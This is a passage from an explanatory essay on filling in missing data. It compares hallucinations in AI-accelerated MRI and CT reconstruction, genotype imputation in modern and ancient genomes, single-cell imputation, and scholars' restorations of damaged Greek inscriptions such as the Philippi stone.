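|---|---|---|
| Plain | all | 2 |
| Plain | half | 22 |
| Plain | a third | 60 |
| Handwritten prior | a third | 42 |
| Trained network | a third | 43 |

The network's image had an SSIM only about 0.03 below that of the plain image made from all the data, but the method flagged 43 windows in the network's image and 2 in the plain one. The method also flags errors other than hallucinations. A plain reconstruction adds nothing to the free part, so by Bhadra's definition it cannot hallucinate there, yet the method flagged 60 windows in the plain image made from a third of the data. Some of the network's 43 flags may therefore mark blur or artefacts that the network failed to repair, and the count does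 not show how many mark invented detail. On balance, the network improved the image but did not bring it close to a full scan.

Kc and colleagues used 188 CT images of one patient to test two models that sharpen coarse images. The first model was trained on smooth images, and the method flagged 3.7% of its windows on smooth images and 6.5% on sharper ones. The second model had better SSIM scores but slightly more flagged windows on both kinds of image, which could mean more hallucinations or more false alarms. One error gave fatty tissue the brightness of air. This could matter a great deal because radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

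The method also misses some errors. It overlooked false details in one CT slice but flagged them in nearby slices. In the brain scans, both this method and Bhadra's map missed distorted folds. The number of flags depends on the settings. For a CT image made from only 36 X-ray angles, a lenient setting flagged nothing, while a stricter one flagged several regions where a medical officer confirmed errors. Kc and colleagues do not report what share of all errors the method finds, and they set its CT threshold using five images from the same patient they tested it on. The method needs a full reference image, so developers and regulators can use it to test a model, but radiologists cannot use it to check an individual fast scan.

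### Diagnosis from reconstructed scans

An invented or missing detail matters most if it changes a diagnosis. In the 2026 prostate study, van Lohuizen and colleagues asked eight radiologists, who averaged 12 years of prostate MRI experience, to rate how likely each of 120 patients was to have significant cancer, which 25 of them had. The researchers reduced the raw data to a third and a sixth and reconstructed the images with a trained model. The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

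| Data used | Scan time (minutes) | Area under the curve, this scan alone | Area under the curve, with other images | Image quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3:18–8:40 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| A third | 1:06–2:53 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| A sixth | 0:33–1:27 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.81 |

Radiologists rated the faster images as good as the full ones or slightly better, but their diagnoses tended to get worse. The fall from 0.86 to 0.80 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but that is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that sixfold acceleration preserves diagnostic performance. To show equivalence, a study must rule out a loss larger than a limit set in advance, as the Swedish mammography trial did for interval cancers. Here the estimated change ranges from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. The radiologists also agreed with one another less on the fastest scans.

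The model's task was also easier than the acceleration factors suggest. Prostate scans normally take the same measurements three times to reduce noise. The threefold version dropped two of the three sets, which made the data noisier but skipped no additional lines. The sixfold version also skipped half of the remaining lines. The acceleration was simulated, and all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines.

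An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a clearer loss. *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues, 2024) used a cancer-detection model in place of radiologists, because hallucinations are uncommon and a human study large enough to measure their effect would be impractical. On 306 test patients at fourfold acceleration, the reconstruction raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78. But the detection model found lesions no better than on the unimproved images, and clearly worse than on full scans. It still flagged 84% of the patients with probable cancer, but correctly classified only 54% of the others as clear, down from 75%.

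In one case the detection model marked a lesion only on the reconstructed scan, and in another it marked one only on the full scan. These differences may reflect the model's training as much as any effect on radiologists, since it was trained only on full scans and may have reacted to an unfamiliar texture. One radiologist compared 30 pairs of images, and at fourfold acceleration the radiologist's judgement of which pairs were inconsistent agreed only weakly with the model's. The 2024 reconstruction also used raw data simulated from finished images, whereas the 2026 program used real raw data from several coils, so the 2024 result probably overstates the harm of newer programs.

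Much evidence supports faster scans, but most of it concerns how the images look. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of scans from 26 patients without knowing which had used Deep Resolve, a commercial program from Siemens Healthineers. The paper reports that the program halved scan time and preserved quality. In a similar blinded comparison at twofold acceleration, reported in *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one neuroradiologist scored the faster images slightly higher on several measures and a second saw almost no difference. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, diagnostic confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.6 on reconstructed images, but a model that removes noise might raise confidence without improving the diagnosis. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response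 to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, found good support for image quality but called for blinded studies that check diagnoses against tissue samples.

Some studies measured diagnostic performance and found little or no loss. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest and colleagues, 2025) describes a heart study that cut scan time from 176 seconds to 6.7 with similar diagnostic performance, although the images looked slightly worse. Muckley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists could use fourfold accelerated knee scans interchangeably with standard ones. These results make a large general loss of accuracy unlikely for moderate acceleration of common examinations. They are weaker evidence about rare false details, which a study of a few dozen patients could easily miss.

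Fransen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 14 commercial products that speed up MRI. They found 21 articles on ten of the products and none on the other four. Only four articles tested diagnostic performance on patients recruited for the purpose, and none analysed hallucinations. The search ended in June 2024 and included at most three articles per product, so more evidence may exist.

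Radiologists do notice false details when they have something to compare the image with. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a program from the same Siemens family, in which image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences. (A sequence is one type of image within an MRI examination.) Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. A high quality rating is therefore weak evidence that an image is free of false detail. The 84.8% covers all new artefacts, and the quoted passage does not give the number that could have misled anyone.

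In two patients, the new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. The researchers could rule out disease because other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional images, showed no lesions there. Similarly, radiologists in the 2026 prostate study lost less accuracy when they also had standard, unaccelerated images. Accelerating every sequence with the same model would save a hospital the most time, but it would make comparing sequences a weaker check, because the model could make similar mistakes in all of them.

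## Inferred genotypes in modern and ancient DNA

A genotyping chip measures a few hundred thousand positions in a person's genome, and researchers usually want millions more. In *Platelet count polygenic scores may modify the effect of aspirin*, a 2026 study of dementia, the chip measured about 850,000 variants and imputation raised the number to more than 19 million, so a model inferred over 95% of the variants.

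### Copying from a reference panel

Imputation programs build their patchwork of copied stretches using the Li and Stephens model. The stretches end where recombination, which cuts and rejoins a person's two copies of each chromosome in every generation, has separated them. *An average-case sublinear forward algorithm for the haploid Li and Stephens model* describes how copying can switch from one reference chromosome to another between neighbouring positions, and how mutation can occasionally change a copied letter.

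In this invented example, the panel has three chromosomes and the chip has measured four positions out of six.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | A | C | G | T | A | C |
| Reference 2 | G | T | A | C | G | T |
| Reference 3 | A | T | A | T | G | C |
| New person | A | ? | G | C | ? | T |

Suppose the copying switches to any particular other chromosome once in 100 steps, and a copied letter is wrong once in 1,000. Copying reference 1 up to position 3 and reference 2 from position 4 explains all four measured letters with a single switch, and puts C at position 2 and G at position 5. Copying reference 1 all the way would need two wrong letters, which is about 10,000 times less likely. The copying could also have started on reference 3, which matches the measured letter at position 1, and switched to reference 1 just before position 3. That would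 put T at position 2, but it needs an extra switch. Adding up all possible paths gives C a probability of about 99% at position 2, although two of the three reference chromosomes have T there.

Real programs do this for both copies of each chromosome, with thousands of reference chromosomes and a switching rate that follows the local rate of recombination. But they can only copy letters that the panel contains, so if the new person really had an A at position 2, the program would still choose between C and T. According to *Opening the Black Box of Imputation Software*, programs such as IMPUTE5 and Minimac4 do not report which reference chromosomes they copied. Users therefore cannot see where a guess came from, whereas epigraphers can read the parallels that Aeneas retrieves.

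### Expected counts and quality scores

For each variant, the program estimates whether a person has zero, one or two copies. Suppose the probabilities are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The expected count is

0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.70 = 1.65

A *hard call* keeps only the most likely answer, which here is 2. If these probabilities are accurate, 100 people who have them carry about 165 copies in total, but hard calls would give 200. Researchers normally use expected counts when testing variants for links with disease, because they keep the uncertainty that hard calls discard.

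When the program has little to go on, its expected counts move towards the population average, as *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) points out. If 30% of chromosomes carry a variant and the program knows nothing else, everyone gets a count of 0.6. The usual quality score measures how much the counts still differ between people:

quality score = variance of the expected counts ÷ 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the variant's frequency, and 2p(1 − p) is the variance that measured counts would have, which is 0.42 for p = 0.3. If the expected counts have a variance of 0.336, the score is 0.8, and if everyone's expected count is 0.6, the score is zero. Programs report this score as r² or Rsq, or give a closely related one called INFO. The score estimates the squared correlation between the imputed and true genotypes without using the true ones.

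The score also indicates the effective sample size. *Calculating Polygenic Risk Scores (PRS) in UK Biobank* quotes the rule that a score of α in M people is roughly equivalent to perfect measurements in αM people. A score of 0.8 in 10,000 people therefore gives about the same power to detect a link between a variant and a trait as perfect measurements in 8,000 people. It does not mean that 80% of the genotypes are right.

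The difference is largest for rare variants. If 1% of chromosomes carry a variant, a program that assigned everyone zero copies would be right for 98% of people but useless. In *Three new pancreatic cancer susceptibility signals* (2016), the most likely imputed genotype for one rare variant matched the measured one in 94.4% of a test group, but the squared correlation was only 0.44.

Researchers drop variants whose score is too low, but they disagree on the cut-off. The aspirin study used 0.3. *Establishing Best Practices for Clinical GWAS* (2025) describes 0.8 as typical, accepts 0.6 to 0.7 for some uncommon variants, and suggests 0.9 for variants of high clinical impact in people of mixed ancestry. Strict cut-offs also discard real findings. *MagicalRsq-X* (2024) describes a replacement score that recovered up to 53 variants that filtering on the ordinary score would have missed, all with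 known links to blood-cell traits.

### Rare variants

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Power of Rare Variant Association Studies by Imputation*, measured how many rare variants imputation misses in 150,119 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. These participants had both chip data and genome sequences, so the researchers could impute from the chips and compare the result with the sequences. They imputed with the panel from TOPMed, a US sequencing programme. Imputation recovered about 65% of the variants that occurred 11 to 20 times in the whole group, and a smaller share of the rarer ones.

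They then looked for links between rare variants and 30 blood measurements. On average, the imputed data produced 42% as many significant variants as sequencing did. For the typical measurement, a third of the variants significant in the imputed data were not significant in the sequenced data.

That third probably overstates the number of false findings, because it includes variants that just missed the significance threshold in the sequenced data. Test results from the two kinds of data correlated at 0.97, so there may have been many near misses. When Dai and colleagues tested whole genes instead of single variants, the share fell to 11%. Imputation also lets researchers study many more people. Extending the imputed analysis to 488,377 participants raised the number of significant rare variants by 28% for traits measured on a scale and about tenfold for diseases.

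Sequencing adds much less for common variants. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (2025) reports only a modest increase in discoveries over imputed data, though sequencing helped narrow down which variant in a region was responsible.

### Populations missing from the panels

Imputation is also worse for people whose relatives are not in the panel. Cahoon, Rui and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Accuracy Across Global Human Populations*, imputed more than 43,000 people from 123 populations with the TOPMed panel. They compared each population with a British group of the same size, using the same measured positions wherever they could. For variants with a frequency of 1% to 5%, the average scores were:

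| Population | People | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinean | 776 | 0.62 |
| Thai | 2,435 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese | 1,264 | 0.78 |
| Saudi | 1,061 | 0.79 |
| Matched European groups | same sizes | 0.90–0.93 |

By the rule for quality scores, the 776 Papua New Guineans are equivalent to about 480 people with measured genotypes, while 776 Europeans would be equivalent to about 700. The true gap is probably wider, because where Cahoon and colleagues could check the score against sequenced genomes, it seemed to overstate accuracy more for non-European than for European populations. A fixed cut-off would therefore let through more bad guesses in the populations with the worst imputation.

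A reference panel gives much more accurate results when it includes people whose ancestry matches that of the people being studied, and size alone does not make up for a poor match. *Sequencing of 53,831 diverse genomes from the NHLBI TOPMed Program* (2021) reports that, in people of African ancestry, the TOPMed panel raised the average quality of inferred genotypes from about 0.17 to 0.96 for variants with a frequency of one in 1,000. South Asians saw no similar gain. *A diverse ancestrally-matched reference panel increases genotype imputation accuracy* reports that a panel of 1,739 people from the GenomeAsia project gave more accurate results for 412 Thai people than TOPMed's panel of 97,256.

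Quality scores can mislead researchers who compare reference panels. In *A haplotype reference panel constructed from 490,319 UK Biobank genomes*, Wienbrandt, Prieß and colleagues (2026) report that their panel, the largest so far, had higher scores than TOPMed for African samples at every frequency. But when they compared the imputed genotypes with known ones, TOPMed had the smaller average error for these samples, again at every frequency. The scores came from two different programs, which may explain part of the contradiction. The comparison with known genotypes is the better evidence, so TOPMed still looks like the better choice for African samples.

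The choice of panel can also affect whether a study reports a finding. Wienbrandt and colleagues reanalysed 835 Italian patients with severe COVID-19 and 1,255 healthy people. A region on chromosome 3 reached the usual significance threshold with the UK Biobank panel but not with TOPMed. The chip measurements were identical, so the difference came entirely from the imputation. The significant result was very probably right, since three independent studies had found the same leading variant.

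Deep-learning programs try to avoid needing a panel by using a collection of genomes to learn which variants occur together. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *BiU-Net* that their network beat Beagle, a standard panel-based program, on three collections and across variant frequencies. They note that earlier networks of this kind often failed on rare variants when the collection was small. In *GenoBERT*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the transformer, the design behind most language models, and aim to address ancestry bias and rare variants.

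These networks still depend on whose genomes they were trained on. One of the BiU-Net test collections, the 1000 Genomes Project, has about 2,500 people, so the results do not show that a network would outperform Beagle with a reference panel of hundreds of thousands of people. A network also makes it no easier to see whose genomes an inferred genotype is based on.

### Ancient genomes

Ancient DNA is damaged as well as scarce, since chemical decay makes some Cs look like Ts. Many researchers avoid guessing by picking one read at random at each position and ignoring the second copy of the chromosome. This method is enough for a rough map of ancestry, but not for analyses that need both copies. GLIMPSE, a program designed for low-coverage genomes, instead uses Bayes' rule to combine the surviving reads with the reference panel.

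Sousa da Mota and colleagues discarded part of the sequence data from ancient genomes and imputed the genotypes with GLIMPSE, which inferred common variants accurately at a coverage of 0.5 or higher. Among the African genomes, however, the error rate at positions where a person's two DNA copies differ reached 18% at a coverage of 1. Accuracy for rare variants was clearly lower in the three oldest individuals, who lived about 32,000 to 45,000 years ago. The researchers also removed one continent's genomes at a time from the reference panel. Without the American genomes, accuracy for rare variants in ancient Native Americans fell from 0.78 to 0.46, while accuracy for common variants fell only from about 0.98 to 0.97.

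Another test did not need a well-sequenced copy of the genome for comparison. It used a mother, father and son from a Neolithic mass grave in Poland, since a child's genotypes must be compatible with those of its parents. At a coverage of one, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the imputed positions broke this rule, depending on the chromosome. At 0.1, about 12% did. The test misses errors that happen to fit the family, but it does not depend on a chosen ground truth, which can itself contain errors. In Sumidouro5, a badly damaged Native American genome, the high-coverage data seem to have contained false variants that imputation corrected.

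Imputation might make ancient people look too modern because the reference panel consists of living people. Most Europeans today have ancestry from herders of the Eurasian steppe, which earlier hunter-gatherers lacked. Sousa da Mota and colleagues checked whether imputation added Steppe ancestry to Loschbour, a western hunter-gatherer. At 1x coverage it did not, and the ancestry shares of the other Europeans also stayed close to the originals. The differences were larger at 0.1x and 0.25x.

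Capodiferro, Planche and colleagues (2026), in *Archaic ancestry inference in imputed ancient human genomes*, thinned and imputed 20 genomes, then looked for DNA inherited from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. At a coverage of 0.5, they still found 97% of the segments visible in the original genomes, but imputation made the segment lengths look more like those in living people. The oldest people should have the longest segments, because recombination had had less time to break them up. The researchers advise against using segment lengths from imputed genomes to date the interbreeding.

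Capodiferro and colleagues also found that a standard precaution, keeping only genotypes with a probability of at least 99%, can cause bias. At a coverage of 0.0625, this filter inflated the measure of Neanderthal ancestry because Neanderthal variants are easier to impute than others, so more of them passed. The bias disappeared when the researchers kept every genotype and weighted it by its probability.

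Strict filters can also leave very little data. Biagini, Becelaere and colleagues (2025), in *Genotype imputation from low-coverage data for medical and population genetic analyses*, imputed 32,769 genomes from Belgian prenatal tests, at an average coverage of about 0.15. No variant passed the 99% filter in every person. Removing variants with low INFO scores still left the imputed people clustered apart from the reference people on a detailed ancestry map. Combining filters fixed this but did not improve predictions of height. A filter that suits one analysis may therefore be useless or harmful in another.

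### Blue eyes read as brown

Errors matter more when a claim about one person depends on a few positions. In *Robust imputation-based method for eye, hair, and skin colour prediction*, Maróti, Nyerki and colleagues (2026) took 31 well-sequenced ancient people and imputed the 41 variants that a forensic system uses to predict colouring. Of the 1,271 combinations of person and variant, 55 produced about 47% of all the errors. These errors persisted even when the researchers imputed from the full high-coverage genomes. Yet the program's quality scores for them were close to 1. Maróti and colleagues attribute these errors to the reference panel, which probably contains few chromosomes like those of the people affected.

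Five of the 31 people had blue eyes according to their full genomes. At a coverage of 0.5, the method nearly always got two of them right, but it predicted brown eyes for the other three in 61%, 59% and 34% of repeated runs. The errors lean towards darker colouring because blue eyes require the same letter on both copies of the key variant, and the program often replaced one. A survey of many thinly sequenced skeletons could therefore undercount blue-eyed people in populations that the panel represents poorly. The quality scores would not reveal this problem, but testing the method on a well-sequenced genome from the same population might.

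Researchers now base claims about disease and natural selection on imputed ancient genomes, but how they check the imputation varies. *Neolithic introgression of IL23R-related protection against chronic inflammatory bowel diseases* (2025) traces protective variants of one gene using imputed genomes from 151 people. The researchers tested the imputation on 24 well-sequenced ancient genomes thinned to 0.5× coverage, the lowest they accepted. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) uses genomes that another team had already imputed for *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024). That team had tested the general accuracy of its method, but a good average can hide errors like those Maróti and colleagues found, which affect particular people at particular positions. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection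 in Europe* (2024) was more cautious and adapted its statistic to work without imputation from modern panels.

### Zeros in single-cell data

Biologists also use "imputation" to mean filling gaps in measurements of gene activity in single cells. The machine detects only some of the molecules in each cell, so many genes are counted as zero. Some zeros are missed readings, while others are real because the gene was inactive. Replacing a real zero with an estimate is *over-imputation*, as *scRNMF* explains. Most programs estimate the missing values from similar cells in the same experiment, without an outside reference panel.

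Averaging similar cells can create correlations that are absent from the original counts. Suppose gene X has counts of 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 in six cells and gene Y has 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0. No cell has counts for both genes, and their correlation is −0.2. If a program classes the first three cells as alike and averages them, both genes become 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. Their correlation is now 1, and a biologist might conclude that the genes work together.

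Andrews and Hemberg (2019), in *False signals induced by single-cell imputation*, warned of this problem, and later developers have built tests for it. *Sparsity-Penalized Stacked Denoising Autoencoders for Imputing Single-Cell RNA-seq Data* (2020) describes simulated data in which half the genes varied independently. Two well-known programs, MAGIC and DCA, created many false correlations among those genes, and the researchers' own program created some. *Prior-guided factorization for reliable imputation of scRNA-seq data* (2026) measures how much gene activity typical of neurons leaks into another type of brain cell, and the reverse. The new method had the least leakage in a comparison run by its own developers.

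The problem persists. *A computational framework to dissect imputation strategies for single-cell histone modification data* (2025) reports that different programs gave visibly different results on the same data, which covers chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. Correlations found only after imputation are therefore weak evidence until someone finds them in the raw counts or in a separate experiment.

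### Which findings geneticists measure directly

Unlike epigraphers, geneticists can usually check an imputed genotype by going back to a stored DNA sample and measuring that position. Doing this for every variant would defeat the purpose of imputation, so they customarily do it only for the few that the conclusion depends on, especially rare ones.

In the pancreatic cancer study, researchers directly measured three imputed variants in 678 people. The squared correlations between the measured and imputed counts were 0.98, 0.90 and 0.37. They then tested the variant with the lowest correlation in 875 more people, and the figure was still only 0.44. A neighbouring variant that is inherited with it gave stronger evidence of a link with cancer, partly because one of the replication studies had measured it directly. The link held up, but the imputed data alone had poorly recorded who carried the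 variant.

Recent studies still follow the custom, at least in part. *Cross-ancestral GWAS identifies 29 variants across head and neck cancer subsites* (2025) checked an imputed variant in the cancer gene TP53 by measuring it in 2,370 samples. The aspirin study measured the two positions that define the APOE types, which strongly affect the risk of dementia, and imputed most of the rest. *Rare and common genetic determinants of metabolic individuality* looked for 245 links between rare variants and blood chemicals in sequenced samples from 3,924 people, but could check only 122. All 122 had effects in the same direction as before, and 118 reached a lenient significance level.

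That result is more reassuring than the one-third failure rate in UK Biobank, but Dai and colleagues were answering an easier question, since they required a variant to pass the full significance threshold again. Nobody seems to have counted how often findings from imputed data are published without any direct measurement.

This remedy is often unavailable for ancient people, because the bone may contain too little DNA for another attempt. Researchers can still check imputed genotypes against the existing reads. Capodiferro and colleagues did this in newly detected Neanderthal and Denisovan segments, at positions where the original genome had no reliable call, and found that the reads poorly supported only about 5% of the imputed genotypes. But the genomes they used had been sequenced more than ten times over, and most ancient genomes have far fewer reads to check against.

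## How a restoration comes to be cited as evidence

When a conclusion depends on one imputed variant, geneticists can usually check it by measuring the stored DNA. Historians who rely on a restored word rarely have anything to check it against, so an argument can depend on it for decades. One long dispute was about seven missing letters in an inscription from Philippi, a city in northern Greece.

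### "To King Alexander"

The inscription records how Alexander the Great settled a dispute over land between the people of Philippi and Thracians who had moved onto their territory. French archaeologists found it in 1936, broken into nine pieces. The top four have been missing since the Second World War, so scholars study the opening lines from paper impressions and from notes that the epigrapher Charles Edson made in 1938. The opening mentions an embassy and then, after a gap, Alexander. Editors restored the phrase as "to King Alexander", supplying the Greek word βασιλέα, "king".

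The word matters because historians disagree about when official documents began to give Macedonian rulers this title. If a city used it early in Alexander's reign, the practice was older than his conquests. In *The King and the Land in the Macedonian Kingdom*, Hammond (1988) discussed the stone and another from Kalindoia, also in Macedonia, and wrote that one of them "ends the long controversy".

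Hammond (1990), in *Inscriptions concerning Philippi and Calindoea in the reign of Alexander the Great*, gave reasons for the restoration. He pointed out that some restorations are obvious because most of the word survives or the phrase is a known formula. He argued that the gap before Alexander's name had to contain "to" and then some description of Alexander, which made "king" "almost certain". He could also cite two stones on which the title survives, the one from Kalindoia and a temple dedication at Priene in Asia Minor.

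The historian Ernst Badian had objected to the restoration in 1989. Badian (1993), in *Alexander and Philippi*, attacked the claim that the gap had to contain a description of Alexander. Once Hammond had assumed that, he was bound to restore "king". Nothing on the stone shows that "to" came first in the gap. If "to" stood directly before Alexander's name, the space before it could have held something else, such as "jointly" or "having travelled up".

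Hammond thought these alternatives were poor. He argued that "jointly" would add nothing, since an embassy always represents its community, and that the journey was irrelevant. Badian answered that rival factions sometimes sent separate embassies (four Spartan ones were once in Rome together) and that Greek inscriptions often mention journeys. He also discounted the other two stones. Hammond had conceded that the people of Kalindoia set theirs up around 323 BC, so it shows only how they referred to Alexander then. The Priene dedication has no secure date, and its lettering closely resembles that of a dedication by Alexander's successors.

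Badian argued that all the evidence for the title in official texts before about 331 BC came from words that editors had put in square brackets. Hammond had treated one possible restoration as nearly certain, and Badian only had to show that others were possible. He did not claim that his own wording was right or that Hammond's theory was false, and he wrote that a new inscription might confirm the theory "tomorrow".

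Hammond replied that the worst restorations combine very few surviving letters with a historical theory, and he offered Badian's as examples. Badian had suggested that four damaged letters in the first line might belong to "Persis", the Persian heartland. That would put the envoys far enough away to explain why the city had the text carved without waiting for them. Later work has gone against this reading, but Badian offered it only as a possibility, and his case against "king" did not depend on it.

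Badian has the stronger argument, and the latest edition follows him on the royal title. In *Der König kehrt zurück*, Bettermann (2025) notes that all earlier editors restored "king", but omits the word. Comparable inscriptions sometimes give the title and sometimes omit it, so the gap does not require it. Kholod, in *On the Representation and Self-representation of the Argead Rulers*, finds no proof that rulers before Philip II, Alexander's father, formally bore the title. The inscription at Philippi may still have included the word, but it cannot be used as evidence that it did.

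### How the brackets drop out of sight

Badian used the phrase "history from square brackets" for arguments that draw historical conclusions from words an editor supplied, as if the object had preserved them. David Sedley, a historian of ancient philosophy, coined the term *bracket blindness* for the reading habit behind such arguments. The forum post *Discussion on Philodemus Fragments* (Kalosyni, 2024) quotes Voula Tsouna's 2007 book on Philodemus, which defines the habit as the tendency to overlook the brackets and so build on "slim or even non-existent evidence".

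Few scholars deliberately ignore the brackets that mark restored text. The brackets' warning weakens in stages, starting when editors build on one another's work. Claude Vatin, the first editor of the Philippi stone, offered wording for one damaged passage but said he meant it to illustrate how the sentence ran, not to restore it. Bettermann writes that a later editor, Miltiades Hatzopoulos, based a restoration on that wording.

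Editors can inherit mistaken readings in the same way. *Hellenica Oxyrhynchia, Col. XIII (G-H), 1-5* re-examines five lines of a papyrus that preserves part of a Greek history, and reports that the more recent editions all follow the first one, repeating six misread letters and four mistakes in the gaps. The editors printed a verb meaning "they preferred", although the gap is too small for its letters. A reader who finds the same text in several editions may think each editor confirmed it, when perhaps only the first worked it out from the papyrus.

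Translation removes more of the warning that text has been restored. A translator can't easily show that half of a Greek word is missing, and too many brackets make a page hard to read. Tsouna bracketed heavily restored passages but left the brackets out where she was confident of the restoration. This is a sensible compromise, and she tells her readers about it. But a philosopher who works from the translation alone cannot tell a confident restoration from a surviving sentence.

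Databases can preserve the marks that show restoration. IOSPE's *Fragments of Text in Greek*, an index to a digital collection of inscriptions, puts square brackets around restored words. However, it uses the same brackets whether an editor supplied one letter or the whole word, so users still have to open the inscription to see how much survives. If a database strips the brackets from its search results, users can't tell from the results that a word was restored and have no reason to check the inscription.

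A historian may cite a conclusion drawn from a restored word without mentioning the letters it was based on. For example, in the first line of the inscription at Philippi, Hatzopoulos restored "from Persis", which has ten letters in Greek. He supplied six of them and dotted the other four as uncertain, so none was a secure reading. From the place-name he dated the inscription to 330 BC, and from the date he concluded that Alexander intended to go home after taking Persepolis. No other known document shows this intention.

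Bettermann checked the letters against the paper impressions, Edson's notes and the surviving pieces. He concluded that the date of 330 rests on a single doubtful letter, the delta, whose strokes have the wrong height and angle. He also discusses a new edition by Paul Iversen, which appeared as he was finishing his own. The three editors read the same line differently.

| Editor | Letters read in the first line | Word restored |
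|---|---|---|
| Hatzopoulos | ΡΣΙΔ | "from Persis" |
| Iversen | ΑΡΣΙΑ | Tharsias, an envoy's name |
| Bettermann | ΙΣΙΣ | none |

Earlier arguments had taken the delta for granted. When Hammond suggested that the letters belonged to an envoy's name, Badian cited a computer search that found only six candidates, none of them plausible. If Iversen is right, the search used the wrong letters and could not have found Tharsias. Bettermann describes one historian who still accepts 330 even without the place-name, because the envoys were away for a long time. But Athenian envoys once spent three months much closer to home, in Macedonia, waiting for Philip to return from Thrace.

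One restoration can also be used to support others. Iversen keeps the older supplement "king" and, Bettermann says, uses it to estimate that a line had about 34 letters, which then guides his other supplements. The estimate is probably close, since two nearly complete lines elsewhere on the stone have about 35 letters, but some of the new supplements depend on the old one.

Bettermann criticizes history from square brackets, but his own argument relies partly on a bracketed word, which shows how hard such words are to avoid in a text this damaged. He dates the inscription to late 335 partly because in it Alexander temporarily forbids anyone to sell or lease out some woodland, which Bettermann connects with an attempt to keep timber from the Athenian fleet. In his text only the last two letters of "woodland" survive, and the first editor had restored "land". The restoration is a good one,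 because the text goes on to treat marshland differently, and even Badian thought it perhaps right.

Editors' confidence did not match the quality of the evidence either. Lazaros Missitzis restored the name of the mountain where the woodland lay as Dysoron and thought this "pretty safe". Hammond called the name geographically very improbable, but Bettermann prints it. In 1988 Hammond "confidently" dated the whole ruling to the winter of 335–334. Two years later he moved it to the spring of 335 and, as Badian remarked, seemed just as confident.

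### When the lost text turns up

New finds sometimes show whether a conjecture was right. *Tereus*, a lost tragedy by Sophocles, is a good test because scholars had long tried to reconstruct it. In the myth, Tereus, the king of Thrace, rapes his wife's sister and cuts out her tongue, and the sisters take revenge by killing his son. Scholars had seventeen fragments to work from, by Fitzpatrick's count. Four come from choral songs that do not help with the plot, and another four are only one or two words long.

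A papyrus from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt, P.Oxy. 5292, then added new text around one of the longer fragments. According to Olson (2020), it seems to confirm that Procne speaks the lines. But the chorus is on stage with her, so the lines can't belong to the prologue, where some scholars had placed them. A shepherd then arrives, apparently with news. Libatique notes that this character was unknown before the papyrus. Olson describes many of the earlier conjectures as "now seemingly proven false", but gives no count in his summary.

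These were conjectures about speakers and scenes, which are harder to get right than a missing word in a formula. The shepherd is the most telling part of the result because nothing in the fragments indicated that he was missing, whereas scholars had Procne's speech and could argue about where it belonged. The find has also led Libatique to propose that Procne addresses the shepherd in another fragment and that the play takes place on an anniversary of her sister's supposed death.

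Conjectures about single words have sometimes done better. Prodi joined two pieces of a papyrus of Greek verse and could then compare the text with its first editors' conjectures. The join confirmed up to three of them, one to the letter, one probably, and one in sense but not in its exact words. A historian who needed only the sense could have relied on all three, but the third would have misled a student of the poet's vocabulary.

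The same join produced a line that does not scan. Prodi thinks a similar phrase in Euripides caused the error, either in this copy or in the one the scribe worked from. A modern editor filling that gap would have supplied a line that scanned, and so would have been wrong about the wording of the papyrus, though possibly right about what the poet wrote. Ancient copyists could let familiar wording override the text in front of them, as modern editors and models can.

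Three successes do not give a success rate, because Prodi did not count the conjectures that failed, and scholars are more likely to mention a brilliant guess than a dull mistake. One scholar quoted by the blog Laudator Temporis Acti (2015) grants that some literary conjectures have proved right, but still calls restoring whole lost words of verse "a mere game". To succeed, a modern scholar would have to compose the same verse as the ancient poet. This verdict is too harsh for official inscriptions, which are more predictable.

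Nobody seems to have counted how often restorations of inscriptions agree with fragments later joined to the stone. But examining the stones has corrected experts' dates. Many epigraphers held that no Athenian public document with an old form of the letter sigma could be later than 446/5 BC. Assael and colleagues describe how photo-enhancement and laser scanning in 1990 confirmed that one such decree, about the Sicilian city of Egesta, dates from 418 BC, forty years later than the traditional date.

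The closest thing to a general accuracy rate for restorations comes from tests on hidden letters. In the Ithaca study, the two graduate students working alone restored about a quarter of the passages correctly. Editors who publish a restoration have more time, can examine the stone and may leave hard gaps open, so they presumably do better. No one knows by how much, so historians who cite a restored word cannot look up how often such words are right.

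### Editors' conjectures in a model's training data

Assael and colleagues kept editors' restorations in Ithaca's training texts to have more text to train on, and marked a missing letter with a hyphen only where the editor had not restored it. They hid up to half of each text at random and trained Ithaca to predict the hidden letters. Some of those letters must have been restorations, so Ithaca learned in part to predict what an editor would supply.

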